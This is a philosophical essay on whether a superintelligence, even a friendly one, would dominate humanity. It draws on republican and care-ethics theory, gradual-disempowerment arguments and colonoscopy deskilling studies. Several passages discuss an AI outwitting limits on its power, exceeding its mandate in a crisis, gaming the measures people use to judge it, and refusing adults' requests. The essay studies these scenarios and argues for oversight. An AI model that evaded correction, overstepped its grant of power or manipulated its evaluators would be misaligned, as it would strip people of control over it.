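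The experiment covered one school subject, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a civilization. It does show that the same technology can weaken people's skills or leave them intact, depending on how it helps. Even the better version didn't raise exam scores, which suggests that fostering growth is harder than avoiding damage. Rousse makes a related distinction between catering to people, which means giving them what they ask for, and caring for them. Caring includes leaving people to put their own concerns into words, so a caring AI would sometimes have to withhold an answer.

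Adults should usually be able to insist on the answer, though. Christian lists several reasons a carer might refuse a request. The carer's own wishes may outweigh it, the person's future self may be grateful, the request may conflict with the person's higher goals, or it may simply be bad for them. Parents can use all of these with a small child. But if an AI could refuse an adult because of its own wishes, or because it thought the request was bad for them, it could overrule anyone it disagreed with. Future gratitude is a poor test too, because a superintelligence could make the person grateful. Higher goals are a better reason if the adult has stated them, as when a gambler asks in advance for help staying away from casinos. The AI could also refuse, as people do, to help someone harm others.

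Ruddick's third aim, raising a child to be socially acceptable, is the most troubling when the children are adults. A human mother prepares her child for a community of adults who have worked out rules and can argue about them. If every human were a baby, only the AIs could decide what sort of person was acceptable. Christian notes that companies already train language models on ratings from paid workers, so that the models give the answers a focus group would like. A caring AI would have to let people decide for themselves what is acceptable and leave them free to change their minds.

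"An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully," Hinton said at Ai4. But an adult can move out, ignore her mother's advice and see her only at weekends. To give people anything like this freedom, a superintelligence would have to help them keep farms, hospitals and courts that they could run themselves, and let them use these even when its own worked better. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents should have no more power over their children than the children's interests require, and the same limit should apply to a superintelligence and the people in its care.

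People might still need AI mothers to protect them from rogue superintelligences, perhaps permanently. But people can accept protection and still govern themselves. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court held that the Cherokee had not given up self-government by accepting the protection of the United States. A superintelligence could likewise protect people permanently without raising them as a mother raises her children.

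## Friendly superintelligence as a benevolent master

Hinton hopes for a superintelligence that cares about people too much to harm them. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people would not be free under such a machine, however well it treated them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) bases this argument on the work of Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher who revived an ancient Roman idea of freedom.

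### Pettit and the kindly master

A free Roman could make the ordinary choices of life without anyone's permission, while a slave depended on the will of a master. A slave with a kind master might do as he liked all day, but he was still a slave. Philosophers who defend this idea of freedom are called republicans, after the Roman republic.

In Pettit's best-known definition, from 1997, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misleading someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it more or less at will. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions therefore dominates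 her, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time.

Power matters even when nobody uses it, partly because it changes how people behave. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes slaves of kind masters who try to guess their masters' wishes, ingratiate themselves and scale down their own ambitions. But Pettit also objects to power that its victims never notice. One of his examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. According to *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, her husband Torvald forbids her almost nothing except macaroons, but he could take away the rest of her freedom whenever he chose.

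Governments interfere with people far more than Torvald does. Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone, provided citizens can effectively contest what they do by voting, going to court or protesting. If the state builds a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think this was just tough luck and that the decision didn't depend on officials' hostility to her.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" for relations between citizens. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, whatever they feel. A slave brave enough to stare his master down still fails, while a timid man who cringes before a neighbour with no power over him can still pass.

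Republican freedom does not require self-sufficiency. Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because he means only not depending on another's *will*. Harriet McBryde Johnson needed help to get out of bed, but she could dismiss the person who helped her. A republican can accept nearly everything care ethicists say about needing others and still object to Torvald's power over Nora in *A Doll's House*.

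### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. Many researchers have since looked for ways to make sure a superintelligence would be friendly, but Sparrow thinks they are addressing the wrong problem.

He argues that a superintelligence could interfere in whatever people chose to do, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. It could do so arbitrarily, because nothing external would force it to consider their interests. It would therefore dominate them even if it were friendly. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. He expects that people would try to please the machine, as dogs please their owners, in case it turned against them.

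Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that only ever interfered for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, because power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

A superintelligence might also consult people, letting them decide what they want and doing only what is needed to bring it about. Sparrow admits that "there is something in this". But he says that power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must listen to its citizens *and* lose its power if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately check a government by overthrowing it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it could stop consulting people at any time.

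Finally, engineers might build a superintelligence that would never harm people. Sparrow replies that if it merely never wants to harm them, it still could, so people would remain subject to its whims. For people to be free, its design would have to make it *unable* to act against their interests, presumably by making it unable to want to. He doubts that humans could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also doubts that a machine with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, and he warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

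The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Most people could not want to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents. The worry about fixed ideas is much stronger. Even if the engineers succeeded, only their generation would have had a say in what the machine valued. Their grandchildren might have no reason to fear it, but they would live under its idea of their interests and could not correct it. Kant objected to an unalterable creed for much the same reason.

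### Ability, will and power

Sparrow also says that people could not pass the eyeball test with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals. But someone of ordinary ability can look a brilliant neighbour in the eye, as long as the neighbour has no power over her. Greater intelligence matters in Sparrow's argument only because he assumes, like most writers on superintelligence, that it would bring power nobody could control.

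It would be hard to get a superintelligence's help without giving it the power to interfere in people's lives. Even one that controlled no machinery and only answered questions could presumably mislead people about their options, which Pettit counts as interference. To be safe, such an adviser would have to give advice that people could check.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, a view Hamilton (2025) discusses in *Digital Domination*. Sparks and Jayaram think government by algorithm could reduce domination by leaving less to the discretion of officials, whose judgement varies with mood, hunger and pride. They add that an algorithm must not simply transmit the will of its makers.

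This may be true of a program that sorts loan applications, but not of a superintelligence. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues goals in changing circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. A superintelligence would certainly do that. If it somehow had no will of its own, its power would belong to whoever gave it orders, and people would have a human master instead.

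A different objection is that everyone is already in this position, since any individual would be helpless if enough other people joined forces against her. Simpson (2017) makes a related argument that republican freedom is impossible, because a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any one of its members. If so, a superintelligence would only be a new source of a familiar vulnerability.

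Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that *can* interfere from the mere possibility of such an agent coming into being. Drivers in a city, for example, jointly keep to the rules of the road, but they cannot jointly attack cyclists, because they have no plan for doing so and none of them could count on the others. Similarly, citizens have ready-made ways to restrain a government, such as elections and lawsuits, but no ready-made plan for persecuting one person.

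If Pettit is right, a superintelligence would differ from the crowd of other people who might turn on someone, because it would be a single agent, already organized and aware of what it could do. People have lived under organized power before, in empires and under slavery, but even a slave owner could lose his power to other human beings, whereas Sparrow's superintelligence could not.

### Luck on God

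The Australian philosopher Morgan Luck replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets it out in steps:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should also want to live without domination.
3. Anyone who should want to live without domination should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.

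Premise 3 rests on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks such a being must also be good, since it would always know the best thing to do and nothing could tempt it to do anything else.

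Sparrow's points all seem to apply to this God. People could not control God's interference, even though it would be well meant, and they could not remove God from power, even if God consulted them first. God cannot want to do evil, but believers do not usually conclude from this that God is not an agent. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this conclusion to trouble believers, as well as atheists who wish there were a God.

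A republican can accept that such a God would dominate us without hoping that there is no God, because God might also bring justice or eternal life, which might be worth some loss of freedom. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, whether it is about God or AI. Domination is a reason not to want something, but other reasons may outweigh it. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. Luck's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks domination settles the matter, but it does not show that domination is harmless.

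The comparison also overlooks that Swinburne's God is necessarily good, while a superintelligence would be friendly only if its makers had built it properly. Although Luck can assume that they had, people deciding whether to build one cannot.

The other difference is that nobody decides whether God exists. Luck also imagines a benevolent alien civilization that could interfere on Earth but would do so only when interfering was right, and he thinks it would be suspect to wish that no such civilization existed. He may be right, but someone could be glad to learn of such aliens and still deny that a few companies were entitled to invite them here on everybody's behalf.

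### Maximal and optimal freedom

Luck's own solution is to revise premise 1. He imagines two futures. In the first, people build a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against their interests. Its inventions make them rich, decadent and frightened of rivals, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life in the galaxy. The second begins the same way, but the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops people before they attack.

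The second future is clearly better, although the superintelligence dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this optimal rather than maximal freedom. A superintelligence that respected it would leave people as free as possible and interfere only when interfering would do more good than harm. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

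Republicans also want someone to stop the parent with the cigarette. They think police and courts can do this without dominating anyone, as long as citizens share control over them. This answer doesn't work in Luck's story, where all of humanity is the culprit and no human institution could be trusted to intervene. He is right that only a power outside human control could then prevent the atrocity. But this justifies a power to stop people from wiping out other civilizations, while Sparrow's superintelligence could interfere in everything people did.

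It is also unclear who would decide which reasons are right. A superintelligence that was sincerely mistaken would interfere just as confidently as one that was right, and the people affected could not correct it. Luck admits he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Optimal freedom may be all we should want from a master we knew to be good, but Pettit's demand for control is meant for people who cannot know whether their master is good.

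Luck adds that if the right kind of agent reduced our freedom, this loss would not make its existence bad. He supports this with the example of parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent. But Anca Gheaus, the philosopher he cites for this, thinks such domination is regrettable even when justified. On her view, people under a good superintelligence would have lost something, even if they had gained more.

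### The feminist challenge

Parents and other carers create a problem for Pettit's theory. Friedman (2008), in *Pettit's civic republicanism and male domination*, argues that a capacity to interfere arbitrarily with someone is often, if not always, also a capacity to help them. Good carers have to respond to situations that nobody foresaw, so nobody can list in advance everything they may do. A carer who can lift Sesha Kittay out of the bath can also leave her in it. If the mere capacity to interfere is domination, then even the best carers dominate the people they look after, and a society could end domination only by ending care.

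Eva Kittay avoids this result by counting a carer's power as domination only when the carer abuses it. But on that definition, Torvald doesn't dominate Nora as long as he is kind to her. Costa (2013), in *Is Neo-Republicanism Bad for Women?*, defends Pettit's account of domination between individuals against some feminist objections, though she thinks his account of domination by the state needs changes to protect women fully. She objects to a wife's economic dependence because it leaves the wife vulnerable to interference, whether or not her husband interferes.

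Pettit's definition partly answers Friedman's objection because it requires that the powerful party be able to interfere at will. A nurse who would lose her job for hurting a patient is strong enough to do it, but she cannot do it at will. The objection still holds in bathrooms and bedrooms, though, because nobody can supervise everything that happens there.

### Gheaus on parents

In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2020) accepts that good parents dominate their children, which Friedman presents as a problem. She first adapts the definition of domination. Babies cannot consent to power or control it, so she calls power over them arbitrary when its holder can set back their interests with impunity.

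Parents have a great deal of such power. Usually nobody checks whether they are fit to raise a child before they take one home. Many countries let them refuse vaccinations that would benefit the child. They can dismiss a nanny the child loves and prevent the two from meeting again. Child protection services catch only some of the worst cases.

Lawmakers could take away some of these powers, but not all. Someone who looks after a child makes many small decisions every day and cannot justify each one to an inspector. Constant monitoring would also destroy the intimacy that children need. In *Republican Families?*, Gheaus adds that vulnerability may be part of what intimacy is, since people who are close to us can hurt us. She concludes that it is good for children if the adults who raise them hold some dominating power, but not if those adults use it.

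She therefore asks for the least dominating arrangement that still gives children adequate care. The main change would be to end parents' monopoly on care. All children would spend a good deal of time in day care, and each might also have non-religious godparents with a right to stay in the child's life. Parents could exclude these adults only for the child's sake. Several adults who saw the child regularly would be more likely to notice abuse, and a child whose parents failed her would have somewhere to go. Older children would also get more say in where they spent their time.

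Gheaus answers the objection that the adults might quarrel by pointing out that we let divorced couples share the care of their children, though they are probably more likely than most to disagree. A bigger difficulty is that compulsory day care would give the state more power over families. Her scheme reduces domination only if the carers are independent of the state as well as of one another.

### The least dominating superintelligence

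Unchecked power would be harder to justify for a superintelligence than for a parent. Adults do not need intimacy with it as children do with their parents, and inspection would not hurt its feelings or wear it out. People could therefore insist on a record of everything it did. Like a carer, it might need some discretion in an emergency, but it could account for its decisions afterwards. Adults can also object, vote and refuse, so it should have to answer to them and not merely serve their interests.

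Gheaus's other proposals suggest three further limits:

- A superintelligence would have only the powers its task required. One that designed vaccines would not also run the courts.
- No single system would control anything people could not live without. Different organizations would run several systems, and none of these could stop people from using another or from relying on human doctors and farmers.
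- Each grant of power would expire unless people voted to renew it, as children outgrow their parents' authority.

The second limit is the hardest to secure. In Pettit's example, a café full of racists dominates a stranger who walks in if each of them knows the others would support him in taunting her or telling her to leave. Several superintelligences would dominate people in the same way if each knew the others would back it. If they were rivals, each might prevent the others from interfering at will, but people would then depend on a rivalry they did not control. Other adults enforce the laws that a child's parents and godparents live under, but there would be no such outsiders to restrain the superintelligences.

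Still, several masters who watch one another are usually safer than one. People could compare what different systems told them and turn to another if one treated them badly. This arrangement could reduce domination considerably without ending it.

People could also choose not to build a superintelligence. Gheaus tolerates some domination of children because they cannot do without carers, but adults have managed without a superintelligence so far. By her standard, building one would be justified only if it met a sufficiently important need that could not be met with less domination. Sparrow similarly concludes that we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Choosing not to build a superintelligence does not help once one exists, or if people need one to protect them from another.

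### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who runs an organization that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) whether a superintelligence could hold even limited authority legitimately. Rost considers a fairly favourable case in which a single system has a narrow job under a constitution, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty, and tries to do it properly. Ordinary governments keep all their other powers. People may suspend or dissolve the system, and they must reauthorize it at regular intervals.

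Rost applies six tests, drawn mostly from standards political theorists use for unelected bodies such as central banks. He tries each test first on a human institution, then on the superintelligence.

| Rost's test | Human example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | A secret formula that judges used in sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
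| Accountability: can others make it explain itself and penalize it? | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had six months in office | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination: can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
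| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience: can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost calls four of these failures structural because they come from the inequality of ability and would arise however engineers built the system. Two of the four are familiar problems. The system would fail the test of resilience because everything would depend on one machine, though several machines that checked one another might solve this. It would fail the test of subsidiarity because its job would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more work because it did well, and it would exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards. Independent courts might hold it to its limits.

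Better institutions would not be enough to make a friendly superintelligence's power over people legitimate. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, although its makers kept the formula secret. The makers could have published the formula, and people could then have understood it. But people might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if it published all of it. It could limit itself to reasoning that people understood, but it would then lose much of what made it worth using.

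When a human institution dominates people, republican theorists recommend replacing its officials or narrowing their powers. If the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability between people and a superintelligence, there is no official to replace. A constitution might give people the right to overrule the superintelligence, but that right would do little good if they could not tell when to use it or if the superintelligence could stop them.

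Rost also thinks the tests would stop working as separate safeguards. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether prices are rising and appoint a new governor. With a superintelligence, nearly every check would depend on people's ability to judge what it was doing, so if they lost that ability, several checks would fail together.

Someone might object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a being that nobody can understand was always going to fail them. He replies that human institutions get mixed results, so the tests don't fail everything. But they could be fair to central banks and still be wrong for a superintelligence. His better reply is that the failures reveal an assumption theorists had never needed to state: that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

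However, existing theory handles domination better than Rost suggests. Pettit would say that a superintelligence dominates people who cannot control it, which is a clear answer, if an unwelcome one. His theory lacks a good way to compare arrangements in which some domination is unavoidable. Gheaus has begun to develop one for children, but other adults can judge whether her arrangements work, while humanity would have to judge its own.

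People would not always need to understand a superintelligence's reasoning to judge what it did. They would know if they were hungry, or if it had closed a newspaper or locked up a neighbour. Rost suggests limiting such a system to work whose results people can judge, though he warns that it might learn to shape the measures they use. People who could see what it did and complain, but not stop it, would still be unfree by Pettit's definition. But they would be much better off than people who could not complain, and a new theory would have to explain how much that difference matters.

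## Dependence with nothing given in return

Most masters have needed the people under them. Roman slave owners lived off their slaves' work, and even Torvald in *A Doll's House* begged Nora to stay. Suppose instead that AI grows a country's food, guards its borders, does its research and runs its government, and needs nothing from the people who live there. They are healthy and well off, but food production would continue even if they all vanished overnight.

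In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a speculative talk for a general audience, the philosopher Dan Williams predicts that advanced AI will erode people's reliance on one another. He expects its largest effects to come from tools that serve people "too well" rather than from machines that attack them. For example, a man might borrow his neighbour's ladder and feed her cat the following month. If each had a machine that could do anything the other could, both would get better service, but they would have no reason to ask each other for help and would stop depending on each other.

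Governments and companies could stop needing people in the same way, with more dangerous results.

### How a state stops needing its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen it missing. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies grow coffee, for example, for people who earn the money to buy it. If AI does the work instead, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

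A state could lose its need for people in several steps, beginning with taxes. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings gains when they are educated and productive, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people. Once AI produces most of a country's wealth, the government can tax that wealth instead, and closing a school no longer reduces its revenue a generation later.

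A ruler who mistreats the population also has to worry about his soldiers and police, because they come from the same families. They may refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow him. Automated forces have no such family ties, and with good enough surveillance they could stop a protest before it began.

Officials and judges also use discretion, as when a clerk sees that a rule was never meant for the family in front of her. AI systems could apply rules more consistently and with less corruption. They could also write laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to find out what they were entitled to. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant.

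By now most citizens have no wages, so the government pays them an allowance from the wealth that AI creates. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this obvious remedy for unemployment makes the political problem worse, because citizens now depend on the government for their income. The whole population is in the position of the welfare claimants Edward Sparer represented, except that the government no longer needs their taxes or their cooperation.

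This can happen without anyone plotting it. Each ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper or because rival states have adopted it, and each system may do exactly what its operators ask. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even if entertainment is almost free.

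The best historical evidence for this mechanism comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to the people they don't tax. The comparison may understate the danger, since oil states still need human police. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so political institutions can survive large oil revenues. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, though, so we can't tell from its example whether those institutions would survive if the state needed nothing from the people.

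*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a fifth of the work, they would keep some of their leverage. This objection affects whether the automated country will ever exist, but not what would happen to people who lived there.

### Unsafe people and degraded people

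Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens of such a state might struggle to keep "basic autonomy and dignity". This conflates the claim that people whom nobody needs are unsafe, which is a prediction about what those in power will do, with the claim that such people are degraded even if everyone always treats them well.

The oxen Bill and Lou are good evidence for the first claim, since the college planned to slaughter them once they could no longer plough. But people can badly need someone and still degrade him. Cotton planters in the American South depended on the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues themselves compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Farmers slaughter those cattle because they need what the cattle provide.

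Being needed protects people only when they can refuse to supply what others need. Taxpayers can cheat or emigrate, workers can strike, and conscripts can desert. Citizens of the automated country would lose this power, because nobody would need what they withheld. They would then be subject to a power they could not control. But the slaves of a kind Roman were also subject to such a power, and their usefulness did not make the relationship less degrading.

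Sesha Kittay is safe even though nobody needs her work, because other people watch over her carers. In the automated country, people's safety would depend on what the AI or its owners wanted, and on laws that no human group could enforce. So it is reasonable to call them unsafe, even if nobody has harmed them yet.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing this. They suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major business decisions they make. These figures would help only while people still had enough power to act on them.

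### What care ethicists can reply

Many people who accept all this would still feel the pauper's old shame at taking everything and giving nothing back.

Care ethicists can answer that people need not repay whoever cares for them. Eva Kittay's principle of doulia, for example, does not require a baby to repay its mother. By the same reasoning, a woman cured by an AI doctor could give something back by helping someone other than the doctor, such as by teaching her nephew to swim.

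She also may not owe the AI anything. If it had no interests, she would owe it nothing, just as she owes nothing to a dishwasher. If it did have interests, it might value her company without needing it, as Sesha's family values Sesha's company, and she would then be giving something in return.

Reciprocity can also mean answering to each other rather than exchanging services. Rousse lists reciprocity, accountability and non-domination among the conditions for caring ethically, so that what matters to one person remains answerable to others' claims. An AI that needed nothing could meet the reciprocity condition if people could challenge what it did and get a real response, but not if it ignored their complaints, however well it fed them.

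Another reply is that people could still care for one another, and would have more time to do so. But AI might be better at it. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people cannot get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, and that AI could supply plenty of both. An old man might prefer an AI's care to that of a daughter who sometimes gets impatient with him.

But people often want a particular person. A grandmother with an excellent nurse still wants her grandson to visit, and a better conversationalist couldn't take his place. No improvement in the nursing would remove that need. Yet many close relationships begin with a practical need for somebody, no matter who. Peggy, for example, first came to look after Sesha because it was a job. In the automated country, nobody would have hired her. People there could still care for one another, but they would have fewer practical reasons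 to start.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a partly hopeful comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them make more elaborate traditional art, spread knowledge of their cultures and strengthen ties between tribes, but they still have little influence within the surrounding states. People in the automated country might likewise have rich and affectionate lives together, even though they had almost no say in how it was run.

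Finally, care ethicists deny that a person's worth ever depended on being useful. If it had, Sesha and every newborn would have had very little. Neither Kittay's test of moral status nor Peter Singer's measures what someone contributes. This is a decisive reply to the claim that people would count for less if nobody needed them. A man who feels worthless without a job has probably absorbed the old idea that a person's standing depends on wages, and his friends would be right to tell him that he is mistaken.

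He may also just miss being useful, which isn't a mistake. A retired nurse who misses her ward has lost something she valued, though her moral status hasn't changed. Care ethicists can't easily dismiss this loss, because they hold that giving care is one of the best things people do.

### Enfeeblement and the skills of care

The nurse remembers how to run a ward, but her great-grandchildren might never learn. Stuart Russell calls such a loss across a whole civilization "enfeeblement". He thinks technical fixes alone cannot prevent it, and wants a culture that prizes "autonomy, agency, and ability".

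People could start losing skills before AI is able to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people and companies stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If students think there will be no work for translators in ten years, few will spend five years learning Hungarian. The shortage of translators then gives people another reason to use AI.

Rousse thinks that the greater danger is a loss of meaning, and that it would come from disuse of four skills:

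- Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something one wasn't looking for, as people are when they fall in love. A dating app that offers a menu of suitable matches leaves less room for it.
- Articulation means turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can use. Once the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, women found it easier to recognize what was happening to them at work and organize against it. Someone who lets an AI write her complaint from the start may never work out what she objects to.
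- Commitment under uncertainty means taking a stand without knowing how it will turn out, or how it will change the person who takes it. Rousse's example is Martin Luther's refusal to recant. An adviser that always found the safest option would give people no practice at this.
- Coordination means making requests and promises, and repairing things when they go wrong. If two friends' AI assistants rearrange a forgotten dinner, neither friend has to apologize.

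Rousse argues that people can never finish caring about something, because there is always more that might go well or badly for it, so they always need these skills. He would build systems that help people find their own words and weigh their own risks.

Rousse's account fits some lives badly. Sesha cannot put a concern into words or make a promise, yet music clearly matters to her. A life can therefore have meaning without all four skills. People who had these skills, or could have had them, would be worse off without them, but their lives would not be worthless. Rousse also says that caring in his sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. An AI could therefore strengthen everybody's skills of care without making them good people.

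Having others meet one's needs doesn't always erode these skills either. Charles Darwin had servants and inherited money, and he spent eight years studying barnacles. His servants cooked his dinner, but he still did his own observing and thinking. Rousse's argument is much stronger against AI that does people's noticing and deciding for them than against AI that only feeds them.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

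Researchers can measure whether disuse erodes a skill, at least for narrow skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who had got used to this help performed without it.

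Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged almost 28 years. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

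However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be partly chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

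Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. They may have lost some skill, and the AI may have made up only part of the loss. But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggested that doctors might be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI fails. The Polish data cannot show whether this happened. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

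In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian team counted polyps at least 5 millimetres across, while the Polish team counted adenomas, so the table's figures are better compared within a row than between rows.

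| Patients with at least one such growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after losing AI than before they had it. Among the six experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. The trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest loss of skill could have gone undetected. But given these results, a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for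 experienced doctors.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a forgotten skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) also found no decline. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from three years at one Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors usually learn something in three years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

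### From one skill to a way of life

The colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about how experts perform when help comes and goes, but much less reason to think that people lose a skill for good. Even if the studies had shown a clear and lasting loss, it would have been the loss of one skill in people who spent the rest of the day talking to patients, arguing with colleagues and bringing up children. People practise Rousse's four skills in all those activities. AI would have to take over most of a person's life to erode them, and no study of a single device can show what that would do.

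Russell's worry is also mainly about people who never learn. The Polish doctors had decades of practice before the AI arrived, so they are poor evidence about a generation that grows up with it. The Turkish students who did worse in an exam after practising mathematics with GPT-4 are slightly better evidence, but they still had teachers who knew mathematics, which later generations might not have.

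People have always lost skills, usually without minding. Few of us can shoe a horse, and we don't think less of ourselves for it, because we learned to do other things and somebody can still shoe the horses. In the automated country, there might be no other useful work to learn and nobody who remembered the old skills. People could still take up hard things for their own sake, as Darwin did. Enfeeblement would lower them only by leaving them less able than they were or could have been, and even that would depend on how they spent their time.

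Losing some skills would also put people in danger. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarizes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people hand over more decisions to AI because it is more efficient than they are. Their abilities then wither, which makes resistance harder, until they can no longer take the decisions back. The skills that matter most here are those needed to notice when things are going wrong and to manage without the AI for a while. A country could let horseshoeing lapse and still keep farmers who could grow food and doctors who could tell whether a treatment worked.

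Keeping such skills means sometimes accepting worse results. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule practice with the AI switched off and check doctors' results both with and without it. But the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more with AI than they had before it, so a patient who came in on a practice day might get a worse examination. Doctors could practise on simulators instead, but nobody could learn to govern a country that way, because citizens and ministers have to make real decisions, including some that the AI would have made better.
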